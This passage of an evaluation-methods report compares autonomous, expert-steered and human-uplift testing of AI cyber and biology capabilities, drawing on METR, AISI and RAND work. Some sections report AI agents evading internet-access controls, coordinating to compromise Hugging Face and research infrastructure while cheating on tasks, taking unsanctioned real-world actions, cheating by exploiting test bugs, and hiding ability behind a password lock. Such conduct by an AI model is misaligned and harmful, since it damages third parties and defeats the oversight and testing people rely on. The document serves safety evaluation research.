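Rarity also matters less for an inability claim than for an estimate of how often attacks will happen. Clymer and colleagues require such a claim to hold in any realistic setting, and GTG-1002 suggests that an attacker with skilled operators is realistic. Agents may also reduce the number of specialists an attack needs. Klein estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI, though it still needed a human operator. If that is right, a group that could recruit one specialist but not ten might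 now attempt a similar campaign. A developer can still exclude such groups from its claim, but it should then say that the claim covers only attackers without expert help.

The opposite objection is that attackers who have experts may not need the model. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) notes in its reporting on GTG-1002 that state hackers "have long had the upper hand, even without AI". If a professional team can already break into a network, its success with an agent does not show that the agent made the attack possible. Gekker and colleagues similarly distinguish absolute risk, which comes directly from an AI system, from marginal risk, the increase over what other technologies already allow.

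A model can still be useful to a team that could do the same work without it. It might let the team attack more targets at once, or let experts outside government do what only states could do before. The evidence from GTG-1002 is stronger for scale than for new abilities. Anthropic reports several simultaneous intrusions and thousands of requests at peak activity, but also that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted in CyberScoop's report that AI gives attackers an advantage in speed and scale, but questioned whether that would make them prefer it to other automation.

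The objection is again stronger against successful runs than against failed ones. Uplift is *T* − *H*, where *T* is the experts' success rate with the agent and *H* is their success rate alone. Since *H* cannot be negative, uplift cannot be greater than *T*. If experts with an agent succeed in 2% of attempts, the agent cannot have raised their success rate by more than two percentage points. This limit applies only to the tested task and the time allowed, so a week of failures does not rule out success in a campaign lasting months.

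When the experts succeed often, evaluators cannot take that shortcut and would have to give the same task to comparable experts without the model.

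## The case for testing the model on its own

The opposing position is that evaluators should run the agent alone, because an agent that can attack without an expert poses dangers that an expert's assistant does not. Far more copies of it could act, and they could do so without being asked. Autonomous runs also have practical advantages for measurement.

### The shortage of experts

Few people can break into a well-defended network, and they can attack only so many targets at once. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, calls this limit "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert intruders, even if its defences are poor, because the experts have more valuable targets. An agent that needs expert supervision lets each expert do more, but the number of experts still limits the number of attacks. An agent that works alone removes that limit.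 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, likewise says that full automation could let attackers operate at a much greater scale.

*Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, distinguishes two kinds of uplift. "Capability uplift" is the automation of work that only skilled people could do, and "throughput uplift" is the ability to run many attacks continuously and in parallel. One tool in the survey gained command-line access in 60% of attempts, at an estimated cost of 30 to 60 US cents per run. A long intrusion would cost much more, but an attacker with autonomous agents could try again using more computing power instead of a specialist's time.

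A constructed example shows how much this could matter. One criminal group has 10 experts, each of whom supervises 3 agents. Another group has no experts and runs 1,000 agents unsupervised. Each agent attempts one intrusion a week, and the supervised agents succeed ten times as often:

- 10 experts × 3 agents × 20% success = 6 intrusions a week
- 1,000 agents × 2% success = 20 intrusions a week

The group without experts breaks into more than three times as many networks as the group with experts. The two groups would break into the same number if the unsupervised agents succeeded in only 0.6% of attempts.

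Such a low rate is hard to detect. If an agent succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, 30 autonomous runs have about a 17% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.994³⁰). Evaluators would need about 500 runs without a success to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The expert-shortage argument therefore supports autonomous testing only if evaluators do far more runs than the ten or so they often do on a large simulated network.

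The example also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of the same model may fail in the same way, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about systems made of several agents. If a hardened target requires a step the model cannot do alone, 1,000 agents will achieve no more than one, while the supervised agents may still succeed. A thousand clumsy attacks might also alert defenders, who could then fix the flaw the agents were exploiting. Large numbers of unsupervised agents are therefore most worrying for the many organisations with weak defences, while expert supervision may still matter more against the few with strong ones.

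### Repeatable results

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, even with the same prompt and settings. METR found this variation large enough to tell evaluators, in its example protocol of March 2024, to track confidence intervals. Suppose a developer needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, but the 95% interval still includes the threshold. The evaluators must then either repeat the tasks until the interval falls below it, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as having crossed it.

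Repeating an autonomous run takes computing power and some checking, while repeating an expert-steered run takes a specialist's time. On the second attempt, the same specialist may be tired and will know more about the test network. A new specialist would not have seen the network but might be better or worse at steering.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. If an expert steers one model through a network this year and a newer model next year, the second result may be better because the expert remembers the route. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), avoids this. AISI gave every model a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had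 doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was that it doubled every 8 months.

Being able to repeat a test quickly also helps when a developer updates a model. AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in 3 of 10 attempts it completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. The institute concluded that capability can jump noticeably without a new model release. A developer that relied on expert-steered runs would have to find new experts for each such version or reuse experts who already knew the test.

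However, conditions that make results comparable can also make them too low. AISI acknowledges that its token limit and simple harness understate what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a trend. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects many models would improve further with more. A developer could use the capped scores to show that one model is better than another, but the scores would be poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

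Autonomous testing still leaves some human variation. AISI measures a task's length by how long an expert would take. It timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest, and different experts might have been faster or slower. But the same task lengths apply to every model, whereas an expert who steers the agent may help one model more than another.

METR also acknowledges that evaluators can adapt their tests to a model's strengths and weaknesses more easily when they work with it interactively than when they use a standard set of tasks written in advance. METR still wanted a test that a small team could specify beforehand and finish in about a month, with as few judgement calls as possible, so that outsiders could check the result.

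Successes are also easier to interpret when nobody helps, because evaluators do not have to decide how much credit a helper deserves.

### Threats without a human operator

In some threat models, no one can steer the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only through extreme sacrifices or not at all. Such systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and prevent people from stopping them. Experts disagree about whether this is plausible. But if evaluators want to test for these abilities, an expert who corrects the agent's plans would supply one that the agent would need to have itself.

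Two incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed that agents can act against real organisations without anyone directing them to. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that a main cause was agents trying to cheat on their test tasks, and it called the case evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

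In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no reports of general-purpose AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) later reported that, according to METR's independent review of the July incident, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages. CyberScoop reported that after the incident, OpenAI warned organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks "require continuous human direction".

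AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case, also in July, which the institute disclosed in August. AISI had run seven models on simulated networks 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The most serious attempts failed, partly because a person reviewing an agent's work refused to approve it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

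AISI urges caution in interpreting the case. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI also does not know whether the agents always understood that their actions were real, or how likely they would be to act this way elsewhere.

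In both cases people had given the agents a hacking task, so neither agent started an attack campaign on its own initiative. But nobody chose the real targets or approved the move from one stage to the next, whereas the human operators of GTG-1002 did both. An expert steering one of these agents would probably have stopped it, so an expert-steered run could have hidden what the agent was able to do alone.

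The July incident also shows that testing a model without people differs from testing one copy of it in isolation, which would have missed what the agents could do together. OpenAI found that by communicating, the agents pooled their work and computing power and could do far more than any of them might have done alone.

The agents' test scores would have been misleading too. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, and some may have no known solution. Agents that were stuck on them still compromised a real company, so failing the assigned tasks was weak evidence of what the agents could do, even without human help.

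### What autonomous runs miss

Evaluators can prefer autonomous runs without claiming that they cover every danger. METR designed its 2024 protocol for systems that can do substantial harm "without humans being the bottleneck". It said that the protocol would not catch risks from models that cannot do substantial computer work by themselves, and that these need separate evaluations. Its examples included:

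- a model with superhuman ability in a narrow scientific field that makes new weapons possible;
- a model whose advice greatly increases the number of people who could create an engineered pandemic;
- a model that makes convincing deepfakes easy to produce, which could undermine people's ability to tell what is true.

METR also mentioned harms such as reinforcing stereotypes. Elsewhere in the protocol, it gave the example of a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using a computer. These models could be dangerous without finishing a long task alone, because people could do the rest.

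In a cyberattack, too, the attacker can direct the operation and use the model only for the steps that previously required a specialist. Irregular is concerned about attacks that aren't limited by the supply of experts, but it also warns that early evaluations had an "autonomy-first bias". They emphasised whether a model could complete a whole intrusion, which obscured its progress on the difficult steps within one.

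Some of the most likely users of AI in attacks have the skills to do this. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), AI-generated code still needs human expertise to be effective, and less skilled attackers often fail to recognise its mistakes. The security company CrowdStrike expects moderately resourced groups to benefit most. They know enough to check and use what a model produces, but previously lacked the resources to work at the speed and scale that AI allows. An agent that fails an autonomous run because of one obvious mistake might therefore succeed when a group like this is using it.

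### Whether a safety margin can cover human help

Supporters of autonomous testing can reply that developers do not need to test the agent with experts if they leave a large enough safety margin. The agent working alone would have to score far enough below the dangerous level that it would stay below it even with expert help.

As before, let *A* be the agent's success rate alone, *T* its success rate with an expert and *c* the dangerous level. If help adds at most *g* percentage points, then *T* is below *c* whenever

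*A* < *c* − *g*

If the dangerous level is 50% and help adds at most 30 points, the agent must succeed in fewer than 20% of autonomous runs. But if the dangerous level is 10%, as in the infrastructure example of Gekker and colleagues, the same margin gives a limit of −20%, which even an agent that never succeeds alone could not meet.

Agents with a success rate of zero can also differ greatly. Suppose two agents attempt an attack with ten stages and neither ever completes it. One cannot get past the second stage, while the other can do nine of the stages but always gets stuck on the same one, which an expert could explain in a sentence. Help might add nothing to the first agent's success rate and 60 percentage points to the second's, so no single margin suits both.

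Evaluators could reduce this problem by measuring how far an agent gets or how difficult a task it can complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never completed AISI's more secure simulated network, but came within two steps of the end in three attempts. A developer that used a margin of even three steps would have to treat those attempts as possible successes with human help.

METR's protocol uses task length instead. It combines an agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths into a "horizon", roughly the length in hours of the longest tasks the agent can handle. Evaluators adjust this figure for improvements they expect from more training or better elicitation before comparing it with the threshold. They could adjust for human help in the same way. If the threshold were 40 hours and experts could at most quadruple an agent's horizon, its horizon without help would have to be below 10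 hours. If experts might increase it eightfold, the limit would drop to 5 hours.

METR also suggested, as a deliberately cautious starting point, that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action. A developer of a leading model could no longer rely on a margin that wide. In AISI's 2026 tests, Mythos Preview completed all six cyber tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, even with the token limit. The exact size of the margin matters more as models get closer to dangerous levels.

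To estimate the size of the margin, evaluators would need to run the same models on the same tasks with and without help, using enough suitably skilled helpers to show how much their results vary. The margin should cover the largest gain a realistic helper could produce, because a margin based on the average gain would be too small for attackers who steer models unusually well. It should also allow for chance variation in the autonomous runs.

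The evaluators would then have to check whether the gain stays the same as models improve. A stronger model might need less help, or it might make better use of each hint, so a margin based on last year's models could be too large or too small. Developers could do these paired runs on a sample of tasks for each new generation and use autonomous runs for everything else. They would still need experts, but for far fewer runs.

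## The rule that evaluators repair only what a non-expert could fix

As a middle course, evaluators can correct an agent's trivial failures but give it no expert help. METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines describe a procedure for this.

Under the guidelines, the score should reflect what the model could do after a plausible amount of post-training enhancement, meaning any improvement made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or better tools. METR gives three reasons for not just measuring the model as it is. People who steal the model, or the developer's own staff, might modify it. If the model is widely available, users will try many ways to improve its performance. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

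Evaluators cannot make every possible improvement to an agent, so they repair a failure by hand if a little more engineering would probably have prevented it. A tester who types "go on" to a stalled agent stands in for a better harness, whereas in human-bounding elicitation the tester stands in for the attacker.

### Development tasks and test tasks

The evaluators divide their tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the agent, and a test set, which they keep for the final score. They start with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and with the best harness available. They then run the agent on the development set and sort its failures into three categories:

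- **Spurious failures** are easy to fix and do not reflect a real limit of the model. One example is an ethical refusal, which a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model might reason incorrectly about a difficult technical concept, for example.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the same fix could cause trouble on other tasks. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, while an agent told to check less may miss errors elsewhere.

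The evaluators fix every spurious failure and try in good faith to fix the rest. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

On the test set, they leave real failures uncorrected. They can treat tradeoffs as spurious, or try to fix them on the development set and accept any that remain. For each spurious failure, METR allows three responses:

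- fix the cause and run the task again;
- patch over the mistake and let the agent continue from that point;
- count the run as a success.

These responses produce different kinds of evidence. A rerun is autonomous if nobody acts during the new attempt, whereas a patched run is assisted. Counting the failure as a success involves no help, but it credits the agent with a result it did not produce and might never have reached, since it could have made another mistake later. This makes it the most cautious choice for a developer who wants to show that a model lacks a capability.

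The guidelines let evaluators be even more cautious by repairing a particular type of real failure, as long as they decide to do so during development and do the same on the test set.

### What counts as a non-expert repair

The non-expert standard applies to failures of disposition, which are habits such as giving up early or waiting for approval. METR counts such a failure as spurious if an attentive person who can follow complex instructions could detect and correct it without expertise in the field or special knowledge of the task. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction, and evaluators should be able to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to recognise it accurately. Evaluators can correct an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are, but no simple instruction will help one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates the difficulty.

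Evaluators may supply missing knowledge only if the same text would help on every task. They may tell the agent the date or explain how its tools work, because they could put this in every prompt. If the agent lacks domain expertise, or a fact or hint that helps with only one task, METR classes this as a real failure. The rule therefore forbids a security specialist who is watching the agent from suggesting its next move.

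Failures caused by bugs in the agent's code, the task or the computing infrastructure are always spurious, even if it takes a skilled engineer to find the bugs. The rule limits only help with the task itself, so evaluators may use expert skill to repair the test.

Emphasizing general fixes makes sense if the aim is to anticipate better software, because a developer or attacker can build a general fix into the harness once and use it against every target. A specific hint needs someone who understands that target. METR designed its guidelines mainly for general autonomous capabilities, where no such person is available, so the rule leaves out the help that skilled operators like those of GTG-1002 could give.

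### Five failures on an invented network

The table applies the rule to an agent that has to find a secret string on a simulated company network.

| Failure | Category | Reason | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into one machine, then stops to ask whether it may continue | Spurious | Anyone could spot this habit, and a general instruction would correct it | Type "go on", change the prompt and rerun, or count a success |
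| The run ends after ten minutes because someone entered the wrong time limit | Spurious | This is a bug in the infrastructure | Correct the limit and rerun |
| The agent does not know that the company's backup program keeps passwords in a readable file | Real | The hint would help only with this task | Leave it as a failure |
| The agent's summary of its earlier work omits a password | Tradeoff | Longer summaries would preserve more but could fill the context on other tasks | Patch it, or leave it after trying to fix the problem on the development set |
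| The agent attacks the web server for six hours and ignores the office computers | Unclear | The category depends on what the agent did in those hours | Decide from the transcript |

If the agent in the last case had sent the same failed command hundreds of times, the failure would be spurious, because anyone could see that this was pointless. But if it had tried a new and reasonable technique each time, a non-expert would see six hours without progress and could not judge whether the next technique was likely to work. METR lists persisting too long with an unpromising strategy and giving up too easily as a tradeoff, since an instruction that corrects either habit can cause the other. If only a security expert could have known that the office computers were the better target, the agent lacked domain knowledge, which is a real failure.

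The wording of the repair matters too. "List the other approaches and consider each one" could go into every prompt, but "try the office computers" is a hint. Even the general reminder can work as a hint if it is well timed, just as "go on" can. Evaluators could prevent this by having the harness issue the reminder at fixed intervals, or by having someone who has not seen the solution issue it.

### Errors in both directions

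According to METR's *Resources*, the collection that includes the guidelines, the procedure can give too low a score if evaluators mistake spurious failures for real ones, and too high a score if they do the reverse. It can also miss weaknesses that are easy to fix but never appear as a specific failure. For example, an agent that works slightly inefficiently at every step may run out of budget without making a specific mistake that a tester could patch.

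METR tried part of the method in August 2024 on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It gave the model a simple harness and 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 6 (4%) as tradeoffs and 68 (45%) as real. If that classification was right, about half of the failures were poor evidence of what the model could not do.

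To test whether repair would turn such failures into successes, METR chose ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. The testers rewound each run to that point, had the model generate several possible next actions and selected the first one without the mistake. They repeated this whenever the mistake returned. The agent then succeeded in four of the ten runs. In three of the six that still failed, it repeated the same or similar actions until it reached its token limit.

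The testers contributed no technical ideas here, because the model proposed every action. They also selected the first acceptable action, not the best one. A hacker who picked the most promising action at each step would be steering the agent, even without proposing any actions.

Ten runs are too few to say how often repair works in general, especially as METR chose a type of failure that was easy to patch. But the result does show how much the choice of response can matter. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and fails in 60, half of them for spurious reasons. If four in ten repaired runs succeed, as in METR's experiment, the scores are:

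- no repair: 40%
- patch the 30 spurious failures: 40 + 12 = 52%
- count the 30 spurious failures as successes: 40 + 30 = 70%

The guidelines permit both patching and counting every spurious failure as a success, but a developer with a danger threshold of 60% would pass the model after the first and fail it after the second. Evaluators should therefore choose how to handle spurious failures before they see the test results, and should also report the score without repairs.

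When METR published the guidelines, it said it had not completed a full evaluation with them or confirmed by experiment that the three categories are natural groups that behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The GPT-4o exercise gives some support to one kind of spurious failure, but it does not show that real failures resist repair, because METR did not try to patch any.

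### How outsiders can check the repairs

An evaluator who works for the developer may be tempted to call an awkward failure real. METR therefore proposes that a third party read the transcripts of the test runs. Each failed run needs a summary of what happened and why, and the reviewer checks whether the evaluators had an acceptable reason to leave the failure uncorrected. For instance, they may have tried and failed to fix a real failure on the development set, or fixed a tradeoff there but found that the fix did not carry over to the test set.

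The non-expert standard makes part of this review easier. A reviewer without security training can look for refusals, premature submissions and broken tools, because spurious failures of disposition are by definition ones a non-expert can see. Confirming that a failure was real is harder, since the reviewer may need expertise to tell a difficult technical problem from a poor set of tools.

The guidelines also list warning signs. If the score fell significantly after evaluators removed or repeated runs, METR would treat that as evidence of manipulation. A much higher score on the development set may mean the evaluators fitted the agent too closely to those tasks. As an optional check, evaluators could apply the whole procedure to a "password-locked" model, which a developer has trained to perform poorly unless it receives a password. If the procedure works, evaluators should be able to uncover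 the hidden ability without the password.

Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically. METR suggests having another team try to improve it later. This is a stronger check than reading transcripts, because the second team might find a way to raise the score that wasn't apparent from any individual failure.

METR wanted stricter limits on correcting successes because a developer could lower a model's score by dismissing them as spurious. It advises evaluators to change and rerun a task because of a spurious success only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task now find it significantly easier than the original human testers did.

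METR (2026) ran into a related problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR tried three ways of scoring the cheating runs and got very different estimates of the model's time horizon, here the length of task that it completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours |
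| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable in a test of software engineering, but in a test of hacking, an agent that extracts hidden source code from the test environment may be showing the ability the evaluators want to measure.

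### Early measurements of post-training gains

The guidelines assume that competent basic elicitation captures most of a model's accessible ability, so evaluators only need to repair what remains. A companion study by METR offers some support for this, although its models date from 2023. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, question answering and a few hacking puzzles.

With a basic harness, the original version of GPT-4, which had only been pretrained on large amounts of text, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30% with the same harness. This gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when METR gave both models its best harness.

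METR then put considerable effort into improving the agent. It added tools for browsing and editing files, changed the prompts and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. With the same model, two open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, which shows that a poor harness can easily make a model look weak.

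METR may have overestimated the early gain, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4 and chose tasks likely to show differences between its agents. It may have underestimated the later gain, because it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's restricted service. The tasks were also not designed to test dangerous capabilities. Since nobody helped the agents during the runs, the study cannot show how large a safety margin for human steering should be.

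### Current practice

METR now appears to make most of its repairs before the scored runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR last updated in May 2026, describes how evaluators choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then launch six independent runs for each test task, about 1,000 in total. They restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, repair faulty tasks and check whether the agent had enough tokens. Several people review runs flagged for possible cheating and decide on any score changes. The description does not include patching an individual run and letting the agent continue.

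METR does not explain the difference from its 2024 guidelines, but the labour required is a likely reason. METR warned at the time that detecting and correcting failures during testing could take a lot of work. The current evaluations already take at least one to two weeks. Repairing 1,000 long runs by hand would take much longer, and would reintroduce the variation between helpers that autonomous runs avoid.

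In November 2025, METR handled spurious failures in another way when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its reviewers read failed runs from an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were ambiguous or required tools that the agent did not have. When METR recalculated the result without seven of these tasks, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because the reviewers had examined only failures. The bias makes the model look more capable, so it does not weaken a claim that the model is unable to do something. Removing the same tasks also raised the score of the earlier GPT-5 by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

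The AI Security Institute also includes repair in its elicitation checklist. Its July 2025 summary lists "detecting and fixing egregious failures" in its guidance on writing prompts and building harnesses. This suggests that testers make these repairs while preparing the agent, but the summary does not define an egregious failure or specify whether testers may correct one during a scored run. The institute also reads transcripts because a success rate alone can hide software bugs and inadequate elicitation, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains.

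Official guidance has not replaced METR's early work. In July 2026, the international network of government institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) still listed METR's example protocol among the documents evaluators should consult on testing agents. METR had released that protocol as a "beta" and an early working draft.

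## The case for controlled uplift trials

An agent's score does not measure how much the agent would help a person, even after evaluators fix its trivial failures. Advocates of uplift trials want evaluators to measure that help directly.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue for controlled uplift trials in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). They object that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful answers from a model, usually ends as soon as one appears. The testers do not find out whether a user could have acted on the answer or done just as well with a search engine.

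Some capability thresholds depend on how much a model helps a particular group of people. OpenAI's High level in biology, for example, concerns help to novices. A trial whose participants resemble the people described in the threshold tests it more directly than an autonomous run, which involves no novice, or an expert-steered run, which involves someone far more skilled.

### How a trial works

Suppose evaluators want to know whether an agent helps novices break into a simulated company network. They recruit 200 novices and randomly assign each one to one of two groups, called arms. The treatment arm gets the agent and the internet, while the control arm gets only the internet. Everyone has eight hours. The evaluators decide beforehand that success means recovering a secret string from a protected server.

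Randomisation matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or better with computers than those who don't. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, and it lets evaluators calculate how large a gap chance alone might leave. A single case doesn't allow that calculation. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one student as she learned to use a hacking agent, and compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried the same puzzles. They ran no significance tests because they had followed only one person.

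The control arm has to represent what people could do without the AI, which is becoming harder to arrange. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The researchers said AI is now built into so many everyday tools that there is often no obvious "without AI" condition. Participants in the control arm can also cheat by using AI. One researcher contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients probably cannot get the drug. Participants also inevitably know whether they have the AI, so their expectations of it may affect how they perform.

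The number of participants determines a trial's statistical power, which is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. As before, let *H* be the success rate of people alone and *T* their success rate with the AI. For 90% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, each arm needs roughly

*n* = 8.6 × [*H*(1 − *H*) + *T*(1 − *T*)] / (*T* − *H*)²

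people. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 86 people per arm. A rise from 2% to 4% is also a doubling, but detecting it takes about 1,250 per arm, because so few people succeed in either one.

Most uplift studies are too small to detect modest effects reliably. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 55 people in each arm, evaluators could reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 45%, but not to 30%. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power in safety studies because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 8.6 to 10.8, so every trial would need about a quarter more people.

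### The RAND trial of cyberattack skills

The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and some with more technical skill. Half could use leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a simulated attack from start to finish.

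Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. RAND treats this as limited evidence that novices benefit more.

Even an 18-point difference can arise by chance in small groups. For example, if two arms of 40 novices each had completion rates of 30% and 48%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 39 points. That result would be compatible both with no uplift and with a model that more than doubled the number of successful novices.

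The participants' progress through the chains is more informative. Novices with AI gained most on the opening questions. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but helped less with the later steps. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. Both figures leave out everyone who failed, so the participants with and without AI may no longer be comparable.

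Refusals also probably made the trial understate the uplift relevant to an inability claim, which has to hold even if someone removes the safeguards. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those lost time because they needed three or more follow-up messages. That is about one in five of all participants with AI access. The refusals do not bias the trial as a test of the models with their safeguards on.

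How participants used the models also mattered. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had chatbots and eight hours to work on the challenges. A chatbot can suggest a command, but the participant has to run it, understand the output and decide what to ask next. After the trial, RAND gave the same challenges to the programming agent Claude Code, running newer models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, with total model costs below US$20. The testers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

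RAND concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that nearly all the trial's participants had failed to complete. The comparison had no control arm and changed both the models and how people used them, so it is not a second trial. One model also used progress that an earlier model had left on the target, so not every attempt had a clean start. Even so, the gap between almost no completions and a full set is too large for these details to explain away. The trial's results on the harder chains poorly predicted what a novice could do with an agent a few months later.

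### A trial in a biology laboratory

Biology poses a different problem, because a person has to carry out the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do this work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to achieve it.

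The researchers took unusual care to keep the comparison fair:

- an independent statistician assigned participants to the arms;
- two coordinators collected samples under anonymous codes and mixed those from the two arms;
- the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI;
- the researchers fixed the main outcome before the trial and the analysis plan before they learned which arm was which.

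Participants in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous exchanges) turned off. Participants in the control arm could use the internet, but the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to an arm.

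The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of 77 people in the AI arm managed this (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The AI arm's completion rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

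Other measures were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI arm succeeded and 55% of the control arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding the others loses some of the protection of randomisation. Of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI arm than in the control arm. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished the core tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

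The low completion rate also explains why a trial this large was inconclusive. The researchers had expected 19% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power. The control rate was only 6.6%, so they would have needed about 350 people per arm to detect a doubling. They estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

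The participants also may not have used the models as effectively as possible. Two-fifths of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a culture might have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and both arms rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA task, the models often proposed wrong sequences or materials. An experienced biologist might have noticed, but novices often lack the knowledge to spot such errors or ask the right follow-up question. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

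### Novices with AI on digital biology tasks

Novices gained much more from AI in another 2026 study, where the tasks needed only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI did better than people without it on seven of the eight sets.

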